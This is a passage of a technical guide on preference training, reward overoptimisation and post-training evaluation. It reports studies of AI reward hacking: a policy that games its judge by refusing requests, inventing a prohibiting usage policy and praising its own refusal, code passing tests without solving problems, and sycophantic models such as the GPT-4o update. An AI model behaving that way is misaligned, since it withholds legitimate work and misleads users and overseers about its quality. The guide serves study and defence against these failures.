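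Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In Lambert's summary of later comparisons, some of which held the data constant, reinforcement learning did slightly better. This is probably because DPO learns from answers collected beforehand. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake during training, no pair in the dataset will correct it, whereas reinforcement learning samples that mistake and scores it. Online versions of DPO close part of this gap by sampling new pairs from the current policy and having a judge or reward model label them.

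Reinforcement learning takes much more computing than DPO. Ettinger and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think with DPO. For its reinforcement learning, they used 56 GPUs to generate answers and another 16 to update the policy. The first full run took about 15 days, which improved software later cut to six.

A small team with a good preference dataset should start with DPO, because it can try several datasets in the time that one reinforcement-learning run takes. Reinforcement learning is worth its cost when the team has a reward it trusts on new answers, such as a unit test or a reward model that has passed checks on the current policy's output. The two also work in sequence, and Olmo 3 provides some of the best public evidence on that. The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Think model on ten benchmarks:

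| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These are single runs of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, so differences of a point could be noise. The rewards came mostly from automatic checks, so the table doesn't show how DPO compares with reinforcement learning on the same preference labels, but it does support running DPO first and then reinforcement learning. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition problem was correct. This helps explain why it was a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes gives.

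Each pair contrasted an answer from a large Qwen3 model with one from a small Qwen3 model, and this contrast was essential. In a separate experiment, DPO raised an earlier checkpoint's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5 because the checkpoint had already learned from better examples.

### Choosing β

There is no standard value of β, and values from different recipes are hard to compare. Olmo 3 used β = 5 for DPO, but its loss divides each answer's log ratio by the number of tokens. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that is equivalent to β = 0.025 in the original formula. In reinforcement learning, the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect on the exact solution as halving β, so a β that worked with one reward model may make the penalty far too weak or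 too strong with another.

In DPO, β also doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves. If each pair has a single label, a wider gap always lowers the loss, as with a reward model. Developers therefore use the learning rate and the amount of data to control the distance too. Ettinger and colleagues varied these two while keeping β fixed. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Competition maths scores were still rising when the other two began to drop, so the best stopping point depends on what the model is for.

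Learning rates don't transfer well either. DPO needs surprisingly low ones, and Olmo 3 Think's was 0.00000008. Yet *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates for its later training than its developers had used for Llama 3.1. Sweeping over a few values takes little compute compared with a failed run.

Many recent recipes for reasoning models remove the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers did so and saw neither instability nor overoptimisation. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit and that longer runs need room to explore. About four fifths of Olmo 3 Think's prompts had rewards from automatic checks, and a judge scored the rest, so its results are weak evidence for dropping the penalty when the only reward is a learned model of people's preferences. In that case I would keep the penalty by default, try β at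 three or four values spaced by factors of two or three, and have people compare the resulting policies.

### Rounds and refreshing the reward model

The exact solution implies that repeating policy training with the latest policy as the new reference model weakens the penalty, even if β stays the same. Suppose the first round at β = 1 produces the policy with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. A second round that uses this policy as its reference model, with the same rewards and β, produces 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is the solution for β = 0.5 from the original reference model. A developer who doesn't intend this should keep measuring the divergence from the original model.

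An extra round is most useful when it brings new information, usually labels on the current policy's answers. There is little public evidence on how often to collect these labels. Bai and colleagues didn't compare their weekly retraining with any other schedule. In many newer recipes the question doesn't arise, because automatic checks or a general-purpose judge score the answers during reinforcement learning.

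A developer who uses a reward model can test whether it has become less accurate as the policy changes. People label 300 pairs of new answers from the current policy, and the developer compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on the original held-out pairs. A drop from 75% to 62% is well outside the margin of error, which is about 5.5 points for the new figure, and would justify pausing policy training to retrain the reward model with the new pairs added to its training data. A fast-growing KL divergence is a good reason to run this test early.

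### The order of stages in recent recipes

Olmo 3's order is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. These are the main settings that Ettinger and colleagues published for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Setting | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO pairs, seen once | 150,000 | 260,000 |
| DPO learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts available | 104,869 | 171,950 |
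| Reinforcement-learning steps | 1,400 | 450 |
| Answers per step | 64 prompts × 8 | 64 prompts × 8 |
| Limits on the probability ratio | 0.8 to 1.272 | 0.8 to 1.272 |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 8,192 |

The algorithm is a version of GRPO that does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. The upper clipping limit on the ratio of new to old token probabilities is looser than the lower one, so the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more in each update.

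Other developers have chosen different orders. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Olmo 3 also has an experimental line, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) says the Instruct line branches off from the Think line after SFT. Starting from the Think model's SFT checkpoint raised the Instruct model's average score after its own SFT from 44.5 to 47.8, without making its answers noticeably longer. No published experiment has compared all these orders on one model, so Olmo 3's order is a well-documented default but may not be the best.

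Each stage improves some abilities at the expense of others, as these scores for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model show:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
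| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on tasks that could be checked automatically, but lowered scores for chat, facts and safety. At 32 billion parameters, the chat score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. A later stage can also fail to repair damage from an earlier one, as Blank and colleagues found with Olmo 3's tendency to give in to pushback. The safety and factual tests therefore need to be run after every stage, while it is still possible to go back to the previous checkpoint.

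The best checkpoint from one stage isn't always the best starting point for the next. Filtering the Instruct pairs to discourage long answers lowered the model's maths scores after DPO, but the model trained on the filtered pairs did better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that concise answers made better use of the 8,192-token limit. They ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave answers the team preferred. They chose the final model based on its scores, the length of its answers and a reading of its output.

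## How optimising a learned reward fails and what to do about it

*Overoptimisation* means raising the learned reward past the point where real quality stops improving and begins to fall. The three-answer example shows how this can happen. The reward model scored the refusal 0, the correct warning 1 and the long page 2. Suppose the true values of these answers to patients are 0, 1 and 0.3, with the page getting 0.3 because its mention of bleeding will help some readers in spite of the false assurance about food. As β falls, the exact solution changes like this:

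| β | Share of answer 3 | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.32 |

The true value peaks near β = 1. As β falls towards that point, the page mostly replaces useless refusals, which is a small gain. Below it, the page mostly replaces correct warnings, and at β = 0.25 patients are worse off than with the untrained model, although the learned reward has risen at every step.

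The peak also depends on the page's true value. Under InstructGPT's evaluation guide, the page would rank below the refusal. If its true value is −1, the policy's true value starts at 0.10 and falls from the first step, reaching −0.24 at β = 1.

### The founding experiment

Tracing this curve with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of the people:

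1. A 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project served as the *gold* model, whose score counted as true quality.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both scores.

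The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the setup. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted those for up to 60,000.

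Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so their peaks came later and were higher. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance, whatever their size.

Random error in the reward explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a score is the sum of real quality, with a variance of 3, and independent noise, with a variance of 1, and both are normally distributed. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then, on average, only 3 points above it in real quality. The gain in reward is larger than the real improvement, but the answers still improve, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in real quality.

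Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this drift away from the training data and concludes that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data, because the data comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

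### What later experiments confirm and revise

DPO follows a similar curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such policies can start to get worse before the first pass through the training data is complete.

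The pattern also appears when a judge supplies the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually received the maximum of 9 from those judges, while the gold judge's scores for them fell. Judges with 14 billion parameters delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

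The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with rewards from a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460. A larger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though steps don't measure the same thing as divergence.

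The most important revision is that a policy can exploit the gold model too. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reasoned at length, the gold judge's scores kept rising and so showed no overoptimisation. The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn about this trick didn't help. On a different benchmark, another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

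Raychev and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Their reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The difference may come from how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues trained their successful judges on the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that stage, as Raychev and colleagues did, their policies also collapsed. Both studies measured policy quality with a gold model, so neither is good evidence for trusting a judge because it reasons.

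### Length

Length is the easiest bias to see. Ettinger and colleagues examined Olmo 3's preference data before filtering. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of those labelled by model size. A policy trained on biased labels can learn the bias. Geng and colleagues trained one policy on pairs labelled by model size and another on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o, and the second policy's answers were about 200 characters longer.

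Some of the bias comes from the DPO loss, which adds up log ratios over all the tokens in each answer (*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, 2024). Suppose an update raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, in the chosen and the rejected answer alike. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, their totals rise by 3 and 1. The gap widens by 2, even though the update did not distinguish good tokens from bad. With the lengths reversed, the gap narrows by 2. Dividing each total by the number of tokens in the answer removes this effect, which is why Curci and colleagues used that version of the loss.

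Developers should log the average answer length throughout training and compare policies at equal length. If length keeps rising while the length-corrected win rate stays flat, the policy is mostly learning to write longer answers. Filtering preference pairs by length is a good remedy when short answers matter. For Olmo 3, this filtering improved the final model and made reinforcement learning more reliable.

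Controlling length doesn't cure overoptimisation in general. In the 2024 experiments on DPO and related methods, adding a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but the win rate still fell at high divergence, perhaps by more than before. A reward model that overrates length probably overrates other features too, which the policy can still exploit.

### Sycophancy learned from raters

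*Sycophancy* is telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Machine-made preference pairs can contain it, as Olmo 3's did, but it can also come from human judgements. Sharma and colleagues found in human preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how policy training can enlarge such a bias.

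Suppose a user writes, "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin as long as I eat first, right?" The reference model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If annotators choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model will score it about 0.5 higher. The exact solution then agrees this often:

| β | Agrees |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
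| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 65% |

Training has turned a mild preference among annotators into a policy that usually confirms a dangerous mistake. For small amounts of training, the rate of agreement rises by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*g*/β, where *p* is the starting rate and *g* is the reward gap. This rise is small when *p* is near zero, so a reference model that rarely agrees with the mistake has some protection. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 0.25 would raise that to 7%.

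The average gap across answers is what matters, and a few lopsided comparisons can change its sign. If agreeing with the user wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds favour correcting the user. So it may be worth having experts label the cases where agreement would do most harm, since their near-unanimous verdicts strongly affect the average.

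Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as expected from the theory. A developer can run this test on a new reward model before training any policy.

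They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the warfarin example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they didn't test whether the policy stays as useful in practice. The method also requires a way to identify false beliefs and detect agreement, including agreement conveyed through tone or omission. A policy trained against an unreliable detector will learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

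### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

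The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also judged that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

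A small calculation shows why the weighting matters. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 1 point above flattery, while the user-rating reward scores flattery 2 points above the correction. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.7. If it has 60%, flattery leads by 0.2. Neither reward has changed, and training now pushes the policy the other way. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

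Before release, OpenAI's automated tests showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Their approval was to be expected, because they were giving much the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch because the user results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

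OpenAI changed the system prompt within days to reduce the harm, then restored the previous model. It also said that it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the episode is a good reason never to approve a new reward using only the kind of feedback it was built from.

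### Answers that persuade without being more correct

Annotators can only reward what looks right to them. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves this problem out, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. They give the example of an early project in which a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a policy they trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels. The policy won more comparisons but gave fewer satisfactory answers.

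Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with rubrics. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) marking the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers but had no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and counted how many of these credits the whole panel rejected:

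| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Late in training with the weak judge, the policy mostly learned how to get credit it hadn't earned. The judge made ordinary mistakes. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, so an answer might get full marks for "warns about bleeding and advises asking a pharmacist" when it did only one of these. It also read in claims that the answer never made, or gave credit for the right topic without the right fact.

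Accurate marking didn't solve the problem either. On medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and under 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. The policy had learned to produce answers like answer 3, which covers every topic but contains a false claim.

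Models made all these judgements, and the researchers ran each setup once, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The practical check is to have someone verify a sample of factual claims from early and late checkpoints. Here the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims, and you could not have seen this from a rising rubric score.

### Loss of variety

As β falls from 1 to 0.25, the policy in the three-answer example goes from writing all three kinds of answer to giving the same one 97% of the time. The exact solution keeps the relative frequencies of answers with equal scores, but it magnifies small differences in score. If two stories differ by 0.1 in reward, which may be only noise in the reward model, and β is 0.02, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e⁵, or about 148.

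In one setting of Raychev and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. The gold judge couldn't penalise this repetition because it compared individual stories, each of which may have read well by itself. Detecting repetition requires comparing answers across prompts, for example by counting shared opening lines or tracking the *entropy* of the policy's token probabilities, which falls as its choices become more predictable.

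Variety matters less when a question has one good answer. In creative work, it is part of the quality. Further training also depends on it, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen an answer that the policy no longer gives. There is little public evidence on remedies, but a larger β or an earlier checkpoint should preserve more variety while giving up some learned reward.

### How well the remedies work

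Each remedy reduces some of these failures and leaves others:

| Remedy | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Slower learning and a reference model to run | Every error in the reward, with less effect |
| Early stopping on an independent judge | Judging answers at every checkpoint | Errors the judge shares, and bad habits learned before the peak |
| Several reward models | Memory and computation for each one | Biases in the data they all learned from |
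| Fresh labels on current outputs | New labels and retraining in every round | The annotators' own biases, including sycophancy |
| Rubrics | Writing criteria, and a judge for every answer | Anything the criteria omit or the judge misreads |
| Checkable rewards | Reference answers or tests | Loopholes in the check, and qualities it can't measure |

**KL penalty.** A stronger penalty mainly slows optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise the score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with non-reasoning judges, adding a penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

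The KL penalty can also do harm. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β in online DPO, and the policy trained with the smallest value scored highest with the gold judge. Those runs may have ended before the weakly penalised policies' gold scores began to fall. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies checkable rewards, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in one setting, because the penalty kept the policy close to the base model's mixture of honest solutions and exploits.

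Updating the reference model may work better than changing β. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy beat both a fixed penalty and one that weakened over time. Some penalty is still sensible when the reward model is unproven, because it gives more time to notice a problem.

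**Early stopping.** The training reward rarely shows when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward was at or near its highest at the final checkpoint, long after the panel's scores had peaked. For the policy trained on medical questions, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

They also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The policy answers each prompt with the rubric shown, and they measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

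Stopping at the right moment only selects the best of the policies that optimising a flawed reward produces. In the warfarin example, the best policy is at β = 1, and it still gives the dangerous page 53% of the time. If a pharmacist corrected the labels so that the reward model swapped the scores of answers 2 and 3, the policy at β = 0.25 would give the correct warning 99% of the time.

**Fresh labels and several reward models.** Labelling the policy's current answers addresses the drift that makes the gold score fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of relabelling, with a gold model supplying the labels. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at high divergence. After four rounds it stayed positive, though some overoptimisation remained and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

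The best method was to train the reward model on the labels from every round and restart the policy from the SFT model each time. Continuing from the latest policy was risky because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models.

Wolf and colleagues also averaged the scores of the reward models from successive rounds, but this gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone, even though every extra model had to score every answer. Combining helped more with reward models of 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round it came close to the results from pooling all the labels. For a small team, paying for more labels looks like the better choice.

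**Rubrics.** A stronger judge is worth the extra resources. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it cut the fall in overall quality by more than half. Rubrics can also include more criteria about what to avoid, though someone has to anticipate each error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any fixed set. This needs no extra judge calls, but it can't supply criteria that nobody wrote.

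**Checkable rewards.** Checkable rewards are the best protection against length bias, flattery and persuasive errors wherever a reliable check exists, because an answer's style can't change the result of a unit test. The policy can still exploit the check, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several defences for a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing exploits from the SFT demonstrations kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalising detected cheating also worked, and it reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

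These defences need a way to tell a real solution from a fake one. The paper recommends filtering the demonstrations when a one-time check is feasible and using a penalty during training otherwise. For the warfarin question, a developer could have a pharmacist remove every demonstration that calls the combination safe, and could then penalise that claim whenever a judge with a drug reference finds it.

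## Checking whether the trained model is safe, accurate and consistent

By the end of training, the policy usually earns more reward than it did at the start and gives answers that people or a judge prefer to the SFT model's. Neither result shows that the policy has become safer, more accurate or more consistent.

The learned reward can rise while real quality falls, and a policy can win more comparisons while getting fewer answers right. Comparisons on single prompts also don't reveal contradictions between answers to reworded versions of the same question. Rare failures barely affect the win rate. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons on 990 everyday prompts and loses all ten on drug interactions still has a win rate of 59.4%.

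### Comparing the model before and after

The right baseline is the checkpoint from just before preference training, which is usually the SFT model. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), shows why. It gave scores for GPT-3, for the model after SFT and for the finished InstructGPT, combined across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After preference training |
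|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The second row covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

Comparing only GPT-3 with InstructGPT credits preference training with improvements that came from SFT. SFT accounts for nearly all of the drop in toxicity between the two models. The rate of invented facts also fell by more than half from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, but it was even lower after SFT, and preference training then more than doubled it. The improvement on TruthfulQA did come from preference training, although Ouyang and colleagues found that the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on that test than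 a GPT-3 of the same size.

A before-and-after test should also cover abilities that nobody meant to change. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the updates. This worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, but some losses remained.

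For a fair comparison, both checkpoints answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The graders don't know which checkpoint produced which answer, and any judge model should not have been used in training. The developer fixes the test set before training starts and keeps its prompts out of the training data.

Evaluators should then compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose that on 500 questions, training corrects 40 answers and spoils 20, so accuracy rises by four points. Only the 60 answers that changed contribute to the margin of error, which is about 1.96 × √60 / 500, or three points. If the two checkpoints had answered different sets of 500 questions, the margin would have been nearly five points, and the same gain could have been due to chance. Comparing by prompt also identifies the 20 spoiled answers, and someone should read all of them.

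### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A safety test needs both requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a public example, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Graders record how often the model answers the harmful requests and how often it refuses the harmless ones.

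A developer who measures only one of these rates can mistake caution for judgement. Here are invented results for an SFT model and two policies trained from it:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 20% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Policy A | 4% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Policy B | 7% | 5% | 3.1 |

On harmful requests alone, policy A looks like the best of the three. But it gets there by refusing more of everything, as the last column shows. That column borrows a measure from signal detection theory. Imagine that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses anything above a cutoff. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests are both normally distributed with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

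$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful refused}) + z(\text{share of harmless answered})$$

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the SFT model this is *z*(0.80) + *z*(0.95), or 0.84 + 1.64, which is about 2.5. Policy A tells the two kinds of request apart no better than before and has only lowered its cutoff. Policy B has become better at telling them apart. The assumption of two normal curves is crude, so *d*′ is better for spotting a moved cutoff than for ranking models that are close together.

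Policy A could still be the right choice if the harmful requests are serious enough. Given 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless requests that resemble them, it would give 16 fewer harmful answers than the SFT model but refuse 180 more of the harmless requests. Most developers would accept that trade if the 16 answers were about weapons and the 180 refused requests were about Python, but if some of those refused requests came from patients asking about warfarin, the refusals would also do harm.

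Graders also have to flag dangerous content in answers to harmless requests. Otherwise answer 3, the page with the false assurance about food, would pass.

The harmful set needs direct requests for harm as well as innocent prompts that might lead to harmful output. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. The advantage disappeared without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones.

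A small test can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. When a test finds no harmful answers, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

Refusal behaviour can also change between versions of one model. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received several variants of OpenAI's model in late October, as described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Variants with the complete set of safeguards, including separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, refused every request on a test about evading biosecurity screening. An early variant with those classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike pre-release versions of earlier models. After SecureBio reported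 this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

The outer filter had hidden a fault in the model, so developers should test the model with and without its filters. They should also rerun the harmless set after a fix like this one, since a model that refuses everything in a field would pass the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports another change of this kind before release. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

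### Errors, abstentions and confidence

A factual question can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention such as "I don't know." A single accuracy score merges the last two. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

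By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. It is also wrong nearly three times as often.

A scoring rule can make the trade-off explicit. Give one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention, and take away *c* points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If a correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0, guessing always improves the expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty. A 3-point penalty means guessing helps only when the model is more than 75% confident. The penalty should be high for the warfarin question but can be zero for a pub quiz.

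A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Developers can measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.

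Suppose that before preference training, a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its calibration error is zero. After training, it answers all 100 with 95% confidence and still gets 75 right. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but its calibration error is now 20 percentage points. A hospital using the model could previously have sent the 50 less confident answers to a pharmacist, but it can no longer use the model's confidence to identify them.

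OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after later training. That later training included supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so the figures don't isolate the effect of preference labels.

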